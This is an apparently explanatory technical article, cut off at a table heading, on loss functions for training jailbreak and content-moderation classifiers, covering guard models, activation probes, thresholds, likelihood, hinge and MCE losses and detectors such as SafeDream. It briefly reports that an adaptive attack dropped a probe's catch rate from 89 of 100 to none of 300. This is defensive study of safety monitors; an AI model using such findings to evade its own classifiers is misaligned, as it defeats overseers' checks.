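# Loss functions for training content-moderation and jailbreak classifiers

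## Safety classifiers and the likelihood loss

A safety classifier is a model that scores whether text is harmful or is a jailbreak, which is an input written to make a language model produce output its safeguards should prevent. Companies that offer language models to the public run safety classifiers on users' prompts, the models' replies or whole conversations. When a score is too high, the system blocks the text or sends it to a slower, more careful check.

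Developers train these classifiers on labelled examples using a loss function, a formula that gives each prediction a number that is larger when the prediction fits its label badly. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to lower the average loss, so the choice of loss function determines which mistakes most influence training. Most safety classifiers use cross-entropy, or likelihood loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The goal in deployment is somewhat different: to miss few attacks while raising very few false alarms. Whether another loss would serve that goal better depends on how likelihood loss works and when its rather strong theoretical guarantees hold.

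### Where the loss applies

Safety classifiers come in three common forms, and the loss enters each at a different place.

An encoder with a classification head is the closest design to an ordinary text classifier. The encoder is a network that processes the whole text at once and turns it into vectors, and the head is a small network that turns a vector into a number. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) presents one with 0.3 billion parameters. Its input lists the tasks and their possible labels before the text, the encoder produces one vector per label, and a two-layer head converts each vector into a score. A prompt is either safe or unsafe, so a softmax function converts the scores for those two labels into probabilities that sum to one. Several of the 14 harm categories or 11 jailbreak strategies can apply at once, so a sigmoid function converts each of their scores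 into a probability separately. The loss is computed from these probabilities and summed over the tasks, and its gradient passes back through the head into the encoder.

A guard model is a safety classifier built from a language model that writes its verdict as text. *DecipherGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes how LlamaGuard, a widely used family of guard models, does this. The network's last layer gives a score to each of the 128,256 tokens (words and pieces of words) in its vocabulary, a softmax turns those scores into probabilities, and the model writes the most probable token. The first token it writes is "safe" or "unsafe".

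Training a guard model means training it to write the right text, so the loss applies to tokens. In *PROACT-Agent* (2026), a guard that checks the safety of AI agents as they run, the target is a short structured record with a field for the label and a field for the reason. The loss adds up the negative log-probability of every token in that record:

$$L = -\sum_i \log P(v_i \mid x, v_{<i}),$$

where $x$ is the input, $v_i$ is the $i$-th token of the target and $v_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. The evaluation counts only the label. If a record ran to forty tokens and one of them carried the verdict, thirty-nine of the forty terms in the loss would concern format and wording.

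Other developers train on the verdict alone, the single token "safe" or "unsafe". This case reduces almost exactly to a two-class classifier. Write $z_u$ and $z_s$ for the scores of the tokens "unsafe" and "safe", and $p_u$ and $p_s$ for their probabilities after the softmax. For a harmful prompt the loss is

$$-\log p_u = -\log \sigma(z_u - z_s) \; - \; \log(p_u + p_s),$$

where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ is the sigmoid. The left-hand term on the right of the equation is likelihood loss for a classifier whose score is the difference $z_u - z_s$. The remaining term penalises any probability that the model spends on other words. It fades once the model has learned to answer in the required form, usually early in training. The difference $z_u - z_s$ also matters at deployment, because it gives the developer a graded score. A developer who only looks at which of the two words comes out has,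 in effect, fixed the threshold at zero.

The cheapest safety classifier to run is the probe, a small classifier, often linear, whose input is the protected model's internal activations, the vectors the model already computes for each token. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each token's activation vector by a vector of weights, averages the results over the prompt and adds a constant. A sigmoid turns the result into a probability, and training minimises cross-entropy against the label of the whole prompt. Training changes only the weights and the constant, not the protected model. In deployment, DeepMind's best probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same check. Other probes,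 such as those in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), score every token as the model generates its reply.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

All of these classifiers give each text a real-valued score $s$, which is higher when harm is more likely. The sigmoid converts this score into a probability, with a score of zero corresponding to 0.5. Harmful text has the label $y = +1$ and benign text has the label $y = -1$. The signed margin $m = ys$ is positive when the score is on the correct side of zero and negative when it is on the wrong side.

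The developer sets a threshold, and the system flags any text that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, where the system flags benign text, but increases misses, where harmful text passes, so an error rate means little without the threshold. Many guard papers nonetheless report a single figure, F1, which combines the share of harmful texts caught with the share of flags that were correct. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts for their small encoder, within 1.7 points of the best guard model they tested, with the threshold for multi-label tasks set at a probability of 0.5. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), which fits a linear probe for jailbreaks with the same default threshold, reports the false-alarm rate beside accuracy, because a classifier can have high accuracy and still block too many safe tasks.

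Two measures take the threshold into account. The ROC curve plots the share of harmful text caught against the share of benign text flagged as the threshold varies. The area under the curve, or AUC, equals the chance that a randomly drawn harmful text scores higher than a randomly drawn benign one, so it is 0.5 for a classifier no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of harmful text caught when the threshold lets the classifier flag only a stated share of benign text, such as 1% or 0.1%.

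A classifier can have a high AUC but low recall at a strict false-alarm rate. Suppose a test set holds 1,000 benign prompts, and ten of them score above every harmful prompt while the other 990 score below every harmful prompt. The AUC is 0.99. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the classifier can flag all ten of those benign prompts, so it catches every attack. At 0.1%, only one false alarm is allowed, so the threshold must be above the scores of the other nine, and recall drops to zero. For a service that handles millions of harmless prompts a day, recall at 0.1% may be the more important measure.

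A threshold's false-alarm rate does not carry over from one body of text to another. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a study of stacked defences, tested a probe with an AUC of 0.933 that caught 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of a general collection of instructions, but it flagged 26% of the benign prompts in the study's benchmark. A quoted rate of 1% is therefore reliable only to the extent that real traffic resembles the calibration text.

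Developers usually deal with all this after training. Kramár and colleagues trained with plain cross-entropy, then used separate data to choose the threshold that minimised a weighted mixture of false alarms and misses, with the most weight on false alarms on ordinary traffic. They also tried a system with two thresholds, which uses the probe's result when its score is very low or very high and sends everything in between to a prompted language model. That combination had a lower error than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the running cost. Both methods apply the developer's preferences about errors only after the loss function has shaped the scores.

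### From likelihood to a loss

Likelihood loss comes from maximum likelihood, a general statistical method for choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable. *A survey and taxonomy of loss functions in machine learning* (Ciampiconi, Elwood and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard derivation in three steps.

A classifier with score $s$ gives harm the probability $\sigma(s)$ and its absence the probability $1 - \sigma(s)$, which equals $\sigma(-s)$. In terms of the signed margin, the probability of the correct label is $\sigma(m)$ in both cases. If the examples are independent, the probability of all $N$ labels together is the product

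$$\prod_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(m_i).$$

A product of thousands of numbers below one is awkward to handle, so take the logarithm, which turns it into a sum and leaves its maximum where it was. Then change the sign, so that the best parameters give the smallest value, and divide by $N$:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \sigma(m_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-m_i}\right).$$

Take one harmful prompt, and suppose that three different classifiers give it probabilities of harm of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.01.

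| Probability of harm | Score | Likelihood loss | Change in loss per unit of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.197 | 0.105 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | −0.50 |
| 0.01 | −4.595 | 4.605 | −0.99 |

The loss for the confident miss in the bottom row is about 44 times the loss for the fairly confident hit in the top row. The last column gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the example's score, which equals the probability of harm minus one. Its magnitude is nearly at its maximum for the confident miss and small, though never zero, for the hit. Even a harmful prompt at 0.99 has a loss of 0.010, so training keeps raising scores that are already above any sensible threshold.

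The size of a drop in the loss also doesn't show whether the number of errors has changed. With a threshold of 0.5, raising the harmful prompt's score from 0.01 to 0.49 lowers the loss by 3.89, but the classifier still misses the prompt. Raising the score from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers the loss by only 0.04, but the classifier then catches it.

### Why not minimise the errors themselves?

Gradient descent cannot minimise the error count directly, though that would seem a more natural objective than the likelihood loss. The error count assigns a loss of 1 to each mistake and 0 otherwise. This loss is a step function of the signed margin, equal to 1 below zero and 0 above. Its slope is zero everywhere except at the step, where it is undefined, so a small change in the parameters almost never changes the count and the gradient gives no direction to move. Other search methods do not solve the problem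 either, because minimising the count on a sample is computationally intractable for many useful families of classifier, as Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006) note in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*.

The solution is a surrogate loss, which gradient descent can optimise in place of the count of errors. Likelihood loss is one such surrogate. Divided by 0.693, its value at a margin of zero, it is at least as large as the step loss at every margin, so its average is never below the error rate. *Deep learning* (2021), a survey of the statistical theory, sets out this simple kind of guarantee for surrogates in general. The guarantee is loose. On this scale the harmful prompt at 0.01 counts as 6.6 errors, and a handful of such prompts can make the bound useless.

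A better guarantee asks whether minimising the surrogate also minimises the error rate. Consider a single text, and let $\eta$ be the probability that it is harmful given everything that the text contains. That probability need not be 0 or 1: a request for a tool that scans a network for open ports may come from an administrator or from an intruder. Say $\eta = 0.7$. Under likelihood loss, a score of $s$ has the expected loss

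$$0.7 \log(1+e^{-s}) + 0.3 \log(1+e^{s}),$$

which is lowest at $s = \log(0.7/0.3) = 0.847$, where it equals 0.611. Now forbid positive scores, so that the classifier cannot flag the text. The best remaining choice is $s = 0$, with an expected loss of 0.693. Being on the wrong side costs more, so minimisation puts the text on the right side.

Bartlett and colleagues use this test to define consistency. A surrogate is consistent if, for every $\eta$ other than one half, the best expected loss with the score on the wrong side is strictly higher than the best expected loss overall. (Their term is "classification-calibrated", which has nothing to do with whether a model's probabilities match observed frequencies.) They show that a convex loss, whose graph never bends downwards, passes exactly when it has a well-defined, negative slope at zero margin. Likelihood loss has a slope of −0.5 there,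 so it passes. The condition excludes some plausible candidates. One of their examples is strictly convex and always decreasing but has a kink at zero, and for a text with a 40% chance of harm its best score is exactly zero, when it should be negative.

Their main theorem turns the definition into a bound. Let $R$ be a classifier's error rate and $R^*$ the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach, and let $R_\phi$ and $R_\phi^*$ be the same two quantities for the surrogate. Then

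$$\psi(R - R^*) \le R_\phi - R_\phi^*,$$

where $\psi$ is a function that depends only on the choice of loss. When the loss is consistent, and only then, driving the right-hand side to zero always drives the excess error to zero as well. For likelihood loss $\psi(\theta)$ is at least $\theta^2/2$, so an excess loss of $\varepsilon$ caps the excess error at $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$.

That cap tightens slowly. A classifier whose average loss is within 0.005 of the optimum has an error rate within 10 percentage points of the optimum, but guaranteeing an error rate within 0.1 percentage points requires a loss within 0.0000005. These are worst cases, and Bartlett and colleagues prove faster rates when few texts are truly ambiguous, but the theorem mostly describes where training ends up in the limit. It also concerns the plain error rate, in which misses and false alarms count equally.

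### The case for likelihood loss

Likelihood loss has a stronger claim than consistency, and anyone who proposes to replace it has to answer this claim first.

Begin with unlimited data, correctly labelled and drawn from the same stream of text that the classifier will meet in use. The average loss in training then equals the expected loss in deployment. Add unlimited capacity, so that the model can give any text any score without disturbing the scores of other texts. Minimising the expected loss now splits into a separate small problem for each text. For a text that is harmful with probability $\eta$, a classifier that gives harm the probability $p$ has the expected loss

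$$-\eta \log p - (1-\eta)\log(1-p).$$

The derivative of the expected log loss with respect to the classifier's output $p$ is $-\eta/p + (1-\eta)/(1-p)$, where $\eta$ is the true probability that the text is harmful. This is zero only at $p = \eta$, so a classifier that minimizes the expected loss on every text outputs the true probability of harm for each one.

In general, a consistent surrogate guarantees only that each text falls on the correct side of one half. A developer who knows the true probability can set a threshold based on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, and flagging every text above that threshold is the best possible policy for that trade-off. If the trade-off changes, the developer can move the threshold without changing the model. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, ranking texts by their probability of harm also gives the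 highest possible recall at every false-alarm rate, including 0.1%.

Under these premises, no other loss can do better than the likelihood loss, though some can do as well. Squared error on the probabilities, for example, has the same minimiser. An argument for a margin loss or another alternative therefore has to depend on at least one of the premises being false, and in practice all of them are false in content moderation.

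Classifiers have limited capacity, and *Multiclass Classification Calibration Functions* (2016) notes that the bounds on error no longer hold when the best classifier is outside the family the model can express. Labels are sometimes wrong. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) took the labels in *ExpGuard* from a majority vote of three language models, whose verdicts on financial prompts agreed with those of experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 1 is full agreement. Inputs can also differ from the training data, and Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. An adversary may choose the inputs, and in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* a probe that caught 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts caught none of 300 after an adaptive attack, which the attacker develops against the classifier being tested. Finally, the threshold is far in the tail of the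 benign scores. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only ten of 10,000 benign training examples score above it, though all 10,000 count equally in the average loss.

An adversary weakens the argument more than an ordinary shift in traffic does, because the attacker searches for texts that the classifier scores wrongly. The ordinary theorem does not settle whether consistency holds under attack, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) treats that as a separate question.

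One can also check the argument's conclusion directly. If guard models gave the true probability of harm, about nine in ten of the texts they score at 0.9 would be harmful. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) reports that nine guard models tested on twelve benchmarks tended to be overconfident, and that under jailbreak attacks their probabilities differed significantly from the observed frequencies. Those models are old by now, and overconfidence alone does not prove that they rank texts badly, since scores can be too extreme and still be in the right order. But a developer cannot treat the output as the true probability and calculate a threshold from misclassification costs alone.

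### What developers use now

Likelihood loss is still the usual choice. It is the default for guard models because the underlying language models were already trained with cross-entropy to predict the next token. *PROACT-Agent* uses "the standard cross-entropy loss". Kramár and colleagues train their probes with unmodified binary cross-entropy, and their findings informed the safeguards on Google's public Gemini models.

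Developers who found the plain loss inadequate have tended to modify it rather than replace it. Zaratiana and colleagues saw overconfident predictions in early experiments and added an entropy term to their encoder's cross-entropy loss. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), an openly released multilingual guard that checks replies, applies cross-entropy to each token of the reply. It gives tokens near the point where harm begins five times the weight in one phase of training and three times in the next.

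## Margin losses

Unlike likelihood loss, a margin loss stops pushing a harmful prompt's score up once it is high enough. It sets a target for the signed margin and is positive only when the margin falls short of the target. The best-known example is hinge loss,

$$L_{\text{hinge}}(m) = \max(0,\; 1 - m).$$

Under hinge loss, an example with a margin of 1 or more has zero loss and zero gradient, so it stops influencing the parameters unless a later step pushes its margin back below 1. Squared hinge loss, $\max(0,\; 1-m)^2$, is also zero at margins of 1 or more, but it squares the shortfall below 1, which smooths out the kink at $m = 1$. Ciampiconi and colleagues list two drawbacks of hinge loss, the kink, which makes optimisation harder, and sensitivity to outliers.

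| Signed margin | Likelihood loss (slope) | Hinge loss (slope) | Squared hinge loss (slope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4.595 | 4.605 (−0.99) | 5.595 (−1) | 31.3 (−11.2) |
| 0 | 0.693 (−0.50) | 1 (−1) | 1 (−2) |
| 0.5 | 0.474 (−0.38) | 0.5 (−1) | 0.25 (−1) |
| 2.197 | 0.105 (−0.10) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The top row shows a harmful prompt to which the classifier gives a 1% probability of harm, and the bottom row shows one to which it gives 90%. In the top row, where the classifier is confidently wrong, hinge loss and likelihood loss have almost the same slope, so they are about equally sensitive to outliers. Squared hinge loss is much more sensitive because its slope is about eleven times as steep. Hinge loss and likelihood loss differ mainly on examples that the classifier already gets right.

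Hinge loss is a consistent surrogate because it is convex and has a slope of −1 at zero margin. Its guarantee is tighter than that of likelihood loss. In the bound that Bartlett and colleagues proved, the function $\psi(\theta)$ is $\theta$ for hinge loss. If the average hinge loss is within 0.005 of the optimum, the excess error rate is therefore at most 0.5 percentage points, whereas the same gap in likelihood loss allows up to 10 percentage points.

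The price is that hinge loss yields no probabilities. Take a text that is harmful with probability 0.7. For scores between −1 and 1, its expected hinge loss is

$$0.7(1-s) + 0.3(1+s) = 1 - 0.4s,$$

and beyond 1 the loss rises again, so the best score is exactly 1. The best score is also 1 for a text with a 51% chance of harm and for one with a 99% chance. Given unlimited data and capacity, then, hinge loss sorts texts into two groups and puts them in no order within each group. A developer who can afford only one false alarm in a thousand has to pick out the worst texts from the upper group, and the ideal hinge score offers no way to do it. Real classifiers have limited capacity and do produce graded scores under hinge loss, but nothing in the loss ties those grades to the probability of harm. Squared hinge loss keeps the information. Its best score is $2\eta - 1$ for a text that is harmful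 with probability $\eta$, or 0.4 here, and a developer can solve for $\eta$.

The target of 1 also means little on its own. A linear classifier with weight vector $w$ can reach it on every example that it classifies correctly by multiplying $w$ by a large enough number, which changes none of its verdicts. The support vector machine (SVM), the classifier most closely associated with hinge loss, therefore adds a penalty on the length of $w$:

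$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \max(0,\; 1 - y_i\, w\cdot x_i) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the feature vector of the $i$-th text. The distance from an example to the decision boundary is its margin divided by $\lVert w \rVert$. If a linear classifier can get every training example right, the shortest $w$ that gives all of them a margin of at least 1 therefore puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. This boundary is the maximum-margin separator, and the nearest examples, the support vectors, determine it alone.

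Additive-margin softmax, a loss from face recognition, solves the same problem by fixing the lengths. It scales each class's weight vector and each feature vector to length one, so the score for class $j$ is $\kappa\cos\theta_j$, where $\theta_j$ is the angle between the two vectors and $\kappa$ is a constant. It then subtracts a margin $\delta$ from the cosine of the correct class $y$ and applies likelihood loss:

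$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\kappa(\cos\theta_y - \delta)}}{e^{\kappa(\cos\theta_y - \delta)} + \sum_{j\neq y} e^{\kappa\cos\theta_j}}.$$

With two classes, this is ordinary likelihood loss on a signed margin reduced by $\kappa\delta$. Suppose $\kappa = 10$ and $\delta = 0.35$, and a harmful prompt has a cosine of 0.6 with the harmful class and 0.2 with the benign one. Its signed margin is 4, and its plain likelihood loss would be 0.018. After the subtraction, the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.474, so training treats a clearly correct classification as a marginal one. Unlike hinge loss, this loss never reaches zero. It also inflates confidence. With these constants, the score that minimizes expected loss for a text with a 70% chance of harm corresponds to a probability of 0.98. Guard models already tend to be overconfident, so a developer who used this loss would have to correct the probabilities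 afterwards.

Other methods apply the margin to an energy computed from all the scores, to the gap between the scores of two texts, or to how far an attacker must move an input.

### How likelihood loss reaches the maximum margin

One argument for ignoring margin losses is that likelihood loss leads to the maximum-margin separator anyway. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) for logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with likelihood loss. Their proof assumes that there is no penalty on the weights and that the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weight vector gives every training example a positive margin.

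On linearly separable data, the logistic loss has no minimum. Once $w$ classifies everything correctly, doubling it doubles every margin and lowers the loss again, so gradient descent keeps lengthening $w$. Suppose two examples lie at distances 1 and 2 from the boundary. When $w$ has length 1, their margins are 1 and 2, and the slope of the loss is about twice as large for the nearer one. When $w$ has length 10, their margins are 10 and 20, and the slope is about 22,000 times as large for the nearer one. Late in training, the gradient therefore comes almost entirely from the examples closest to the boundary, which are the support vectors, so the direction of $w$ turns towards the SVM's solution even though the loss includes no explicit margin.

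*Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2018) examines which losses lead gradient descent to the maximum-margin separator. The result holds for any initial weights if the steps are small enough, and gradient descent converges to the maximum margin at the best possible rate when the loss has an exponential tail, as likelihood loss does. The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) explains that many separators fit the training set but only some generalise well to new data, and that standard bounds favour those with a large margin.

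On separable data, hinge loss without a penalty falls to zero once every margin reaches 1. Gradient descent then stops at whatever separator it has reached, which depends on where it started. Unpenalised hinge loss can therefore end with a smaller margin than likelihood loss.

### Do the premises hold for a fine-tuned classifier?

A probe's training data is plausibly separable when there are few examples. *SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) detects jailbreaks using a layer of Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, that represents each token by 3,584 numbers. A linear classifier can perfectly separate up to 3,584 prompts, whatever their labels, if their activation vectors are linearly independent. With more prompts, separation isn't guaranteed, and no classifier can separate a training set that contains the same request once as harmful and once as benign. Full fine-tuning gives a model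 far more capacity than a probe, so it can often fit every training label, including the wrong ones.

Separable data is not enough to make scores grow without limit if the developer has altered the loss. Yan and colleagues train their detector on soft labels, the share of three other classifiers that flag a reply. When two of the three flag it, the best score is $\log 2 = 0.69$, and a higher score increases the loss. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard model whose loss on harmless prompts is cross-entropy plus a penalty for moving away from the verdict probabilities that the guard gave before fine-tuning. The best scores for those prompts are therefore finite too. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step, also prevents them from growing without limit.

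The theorem's second premise is very long training. Soudry and colleagues show that the direction of the weights converges much more slowly than the loss. If the loss falls in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, the remaining error in direction falls roughly as $1/\log t$. Halving the error that remains after 10,000 steps would therefore take about 100 million steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly describes a late phase in which the weights grow while their direction slowly rotates. The direction can still be improving after the loss on held-out data starts to rise, so a developer who stops training at that point can cut the improvement short. Yan and colleagues stop early in this way, and they use the optimiser AdamW with weight decay, whereas the theorem assumes plain gradient descent.

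The theorem's third premise, fixed features, fails whenever developers fine-tune the whole network, and the effect can be large. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) compared fixed and fine-tuned features using BERT, a small encoder, over 30 random splits of their data. Logistic regression on BERT's original features had an AUC of 0.912 and missed 18.9% of jailbreaks. BERT fine-tuned end to end had an AUC of 0.997 and missed 1.7%. Most of that improvement came from changes to the features.

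*Position* (2026) summarises work by Lyu and Li, who extended the result to some networks whose features change during training. These are homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Lyu and Li also observed margins growing on small image-recognition datasets after the training error had reached zero. Safety classifiers mostly use transformers, whose normalisation layers and skip connections break the scaling rule. The experiments make a similar tendency in transformers plausible but don't establish it.

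The argument is strongest for a linear probe on frozen activations, trained for a long time on separable data without weight decay. If two such probes have weight vectors that point in the same direction, they rank all texts identically. They then have the same AUC and the same recall at every false-alarm rate, so the choice of loss would hardly matter. For a guard model fine-tuned end to end, the theory gives a reason to expect large margins from likelihood training, but experiments are needed to measure any remaining difference between losses.

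### Wrong labels

Wrong labels can do more damage when the training set is separable. A harmful prompt labelled benign usually lies among other harmful prompts, so a separator that fits the wrong label has to pass close to that prompt. The prompt is then likely to become a support vector, one of the few examples that determine the boundary.

Hinge loss does not protect against this, and a short calculation shows why. Flipping the label of an example turns its margin from $m$ into $-m$. Under likelihood loss the change in its loss is

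$$\log(1+e^{m}) - \log(1+e^{-m}) = m,$$

and under hinge loss it is $1 + m$ for any margin above 1. For a prompt with a margin of 10, one wrong label adds 10 to the likelihood loss or 11 to the hinge loss. Either way, a wrong label costs more as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer.

Limiting the weights is another way to contain the damage, because a linear classifier's margin cannot exceed the length of $w$ times the length of the feature vector. Cui, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning*, develop this idea for general machine learning and do not test it on safety classifiers. Their method lets the training loss rise 5% to 15% above that of an ordinary fit and, within that limit, looks for the classifier whose loss grows least as the data shift. One version caps the distance between the weight vectors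 of any two classes at $k$. For cross-entropy, they prove that if a fraction $q$ of the labels is wrong, the average loss on the true labels differs from the average loss on the corrupted ones by at most $\phi k q$, where $\phi$ is the length of the longest feature vector.

One experiment tested the approach on heart disease prediction, using 918 patient records. It flipped a share of the training labels, kept the test labels clean, and compared an ordinary hinge-loss classifier with versions that used the method. Accuracy was similar across the models. The capped version's AUC was steadier as the share of wrong labels grew, and it was the highest of the models tested at high noise levels. With one label in ten flipped, the ordinary hinge classifier more often ranked a healthy patient far above a sick one. In tests with more than two classes and many wrong labels, however, the cap could make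 the classifier underfit the data.

None of this shows that hinge loss is better than likelihood loss. Cui and colleagues count logistic loss as "hinge-type", and the same cap applies to it. In their experiment, the underlying hinge loss stayed the same, and the benefit came from controlling sensitivity to shifts in the data.

### Comparisons on safety data

Several jailbreak detectors use SVMs. *GUARD-SLM* (2026) trains one on the activation vector of a prompt's last token, taken from a single layer of a small language model. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) instead uses the model's output, taking the 50 highest token scores at each of five positions and converting them to negative log-probabilities. The resulting 250 numbers are the input to an SVM, which performed best of the classifiers tried.

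Both detectors use a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, which scores a new prompt by its similarity to the support vectors and so allows a curved decision boundary. Standard logistic regression has a flat boundary. If an RBF SVM beats logistic regression, the curvature may well be the reason, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of hinge loss.

The type of model can affect results even when the loss stays the same. In *MoJE*, Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues (2024) used word counts to train two jailbreak detectors, one with logistic regression and one with XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For two-class problems, XGBoost normally minimises the same likelihood loss as logistic regression. XGBoost had a higher AUC (0.995 against 0.982) and a larger share of its flags were correct (97.1% against 91.2%), but it caught a slightly smaller share of jailbreaks (88.0%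 against 89.9%). Hawkins and colleagues used weighted word counts and found a larger gap in AUC, with 0.954 for logistic regression and 0.987 for LightGBM, another method that combines decision trees. Neither study includes an SVM, so neither can settle the question about hinge loss.

A linear SVM and logistic regression trained on the same features give a much cleaner comparison of losses, because both have a flat decision boundary. *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?* (2025) includes this pair, along with an RBF SVM and a random forest. It compresses the activations of a language model's layers by tensor decomposition, which summarises a large array of numbers with a few factors, and trains each classifier on the compressed activations from a public set of jailbreak and benign prompts. The study reports effective detection across layers, but it was designed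 to show that these features are good enough for simple classifiers, so it is better evidence about the features than about the losses.

The evidence is even thinner for guard models, with no known controlled comparison of a margin loss and likelihood loss on the same fine-tuned model. Such a comparison would involve fine-tuning one base model on one dataset with each loss, tuning the learning rate and weight decay separately for each, and comparing recall at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

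### The margin term in SafeDream

SafeDream, the detector by Yan and colleagues, trains with a margin as one part of a larger loss. It is designed to detect jailbreaks that unfold over several turns. At each turn, it compresses the protected model's activations into 69 numbers, which a small classifier converts into a risk between 0 and 1. The detector keeps a running total of the evidence and raises an alarm when the total gets high enough.

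When the total is suspicious but not conclusive, SafeDream simulates what might come next. A small transformer predicts how the 69 numbers would change over three more turns, in eight simulated conversations that continue with attack messages and eight that continue with benign ones. If the attack versions end with much more accumulated risk than the benign versions, the system raises an early alarm. This works only if the classifier gives the two kinds of simulated future clearly different risks, and the following loss trains it to do so:

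$$L = \max\bigl(0,\; 0.3 - (r_a - r_b)\bigr) + 0.5\,\bigl[-\log r_a - \log(1 - r_b)\bigr],$$

where $r_a$ is the risk at the end of a simulated attack and $r_b$ the risk at the end of a simulated benign conversation.

The margin term is a hinge on the gap between the attack risk and the benign risk, and it falls to zero once the gap reaches 0.3. If the risks are 0.6 and 0.5, the gap is 0.1 and the term is 0.2. Risks of 0.9 and 0.8 give the same value, although the benign future now looks dangerous. The cross-entropy term prevents this by pulling the attack risk towards 1 and the benign risk towards 0, and it keeps widening the gap after the margin term reaches zero.

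The two terms are therefore compatible, because the cross-entropy term is lowest at a gap of 1, where the margin term is already zero. The margin term affects training only while the gap is small. At risks of 0.6 and 0.5 its effect is substantial, since its slope with respect to the attack risk is −1, compared with −0.83 for the cross-entropy term. It may speed up learning or help with difficult conversations, but it isn't obvious that the finished classifier would be worse without it.

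On XGuard-Train, a set of about 30,000 multi-turn attacks, Yan and colleagues report that SafeDream had an AUC of 0.908 and a false-alarm rate of 7.9%, and raised alarms an average of 1.11 turns before the protected model complied. Without the simulated futures, recall fell from 88.7% to 75.4%, the false-alarm rate rose to 10.2%, and the average warning shrank to 0.53 turns. A variant that simulated only attacks had a recall of 86.2% but a false-alarm rate of 25.6%, so the comparison with benign futures helps SafeDream avoid false alarms. Yan and colleagues did not test a version that drops the margin term and keeps the cross-entropy term, so the results don't show how much the margin contributes.

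## Smoothed error measures

A smoothed error is a bounded, differentiable approximation to the count of errors. It is close to 0 for a text well on the right side of the threshold and close to 1 for a text well on the wrong side, and it slopes in between, so gradient descent can reduce it. Unlike hinge loss, it differs from likelihood loss mainly on examples that the classifier gets wrong. Because the loss on each example is at most 1, a prompt that the classifier misses badly adds little more to the total loss than one that it misses narrowly.

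### Minimum classification error training

The idea has a long history in speech recognition. Juang and Katagiri (1992), in *Discriminative learning for minimum error classification*, proposed a way to minimise the probability of misclassification on a training set more directly than earlier methods. Their companion article, *Discriminative training* (1992), stresses that the method does not require estimating any probability distribution. Juang, Chou and Lee (1997), in *Minimum Classification Error Rate Methods for Speech Recognition*, set out the full procedure, usually called MCE, in three steps.

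The first step turns the classifier's decision into a number. Suppose there are $M$ classes, the classifier gives class $j$ the score $g_j(x)$, and the correct class is $k$. The misclassification measure compares the correct class with its competitors:

$$d_k(x) = -g_k(x) + \frac{1}{\nu}\log\left[\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{j\neq k} e^{\nu g_j(x)}\right].$$

The measure is positive when the competing classes outscore the correct class. The constant $\nu$ sets how much the weaker competitors count. For example, a classifier that sorts harmful prompts into three categories might give the correct one a score of 2.0 and the others 1.9 and 1.0. With $\nu = 1$ the measure is −0.45, which suggests a fairly safe margin. With $\nu = 5$ it is −0.24, and as $\nu$ grows it approaches −0.1, the strongest competitor's score minus the correct class's score.

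The second step puts the measure inside a sigmoid, $\ell = 1/(1+e^{-\gamma d_k})$, where $\gamma$ controls the slope. The third step averages $\ell$ over the training set, which gives a smooth estimate of the error rate.

A safety classifier with two classes has only one competitor to consider, so $\nu$ drops out and the misclassification measure is simply the signed margin with its sign reversed. The loss becomes

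$$\ell(m) = \sigma(-\gamma m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{\gamma m}}.$$

A larger $\gamma$ makes this curve closer to the error count. At a margin of 0.5, where the classifier is right and the true count is 0, the loss is 0.378 with $\gamma = 1$ and 0.007 with $\gamma = 10$. But a larger $\gamma$ also leaves more examples with almost no influence on training. The slope is at least a tenth of its maximum for margins between about −3.6 and 3.6 with $\gamma = 1$, but only between about −0.36 and 0.36 with $\gamma = 10$. In the limit the loss becomes the step function, which gradient descent cannot use. Multiplying all the scores by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\gamma$ by ten, so the loss also becomes steeper if the classifier's weights grow during training.

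### What the sigmoid does to a bad miss

The table compares the losses at four margins, with $\gamma = 1$. The gradient columns give the size of the slope with respect to the score.

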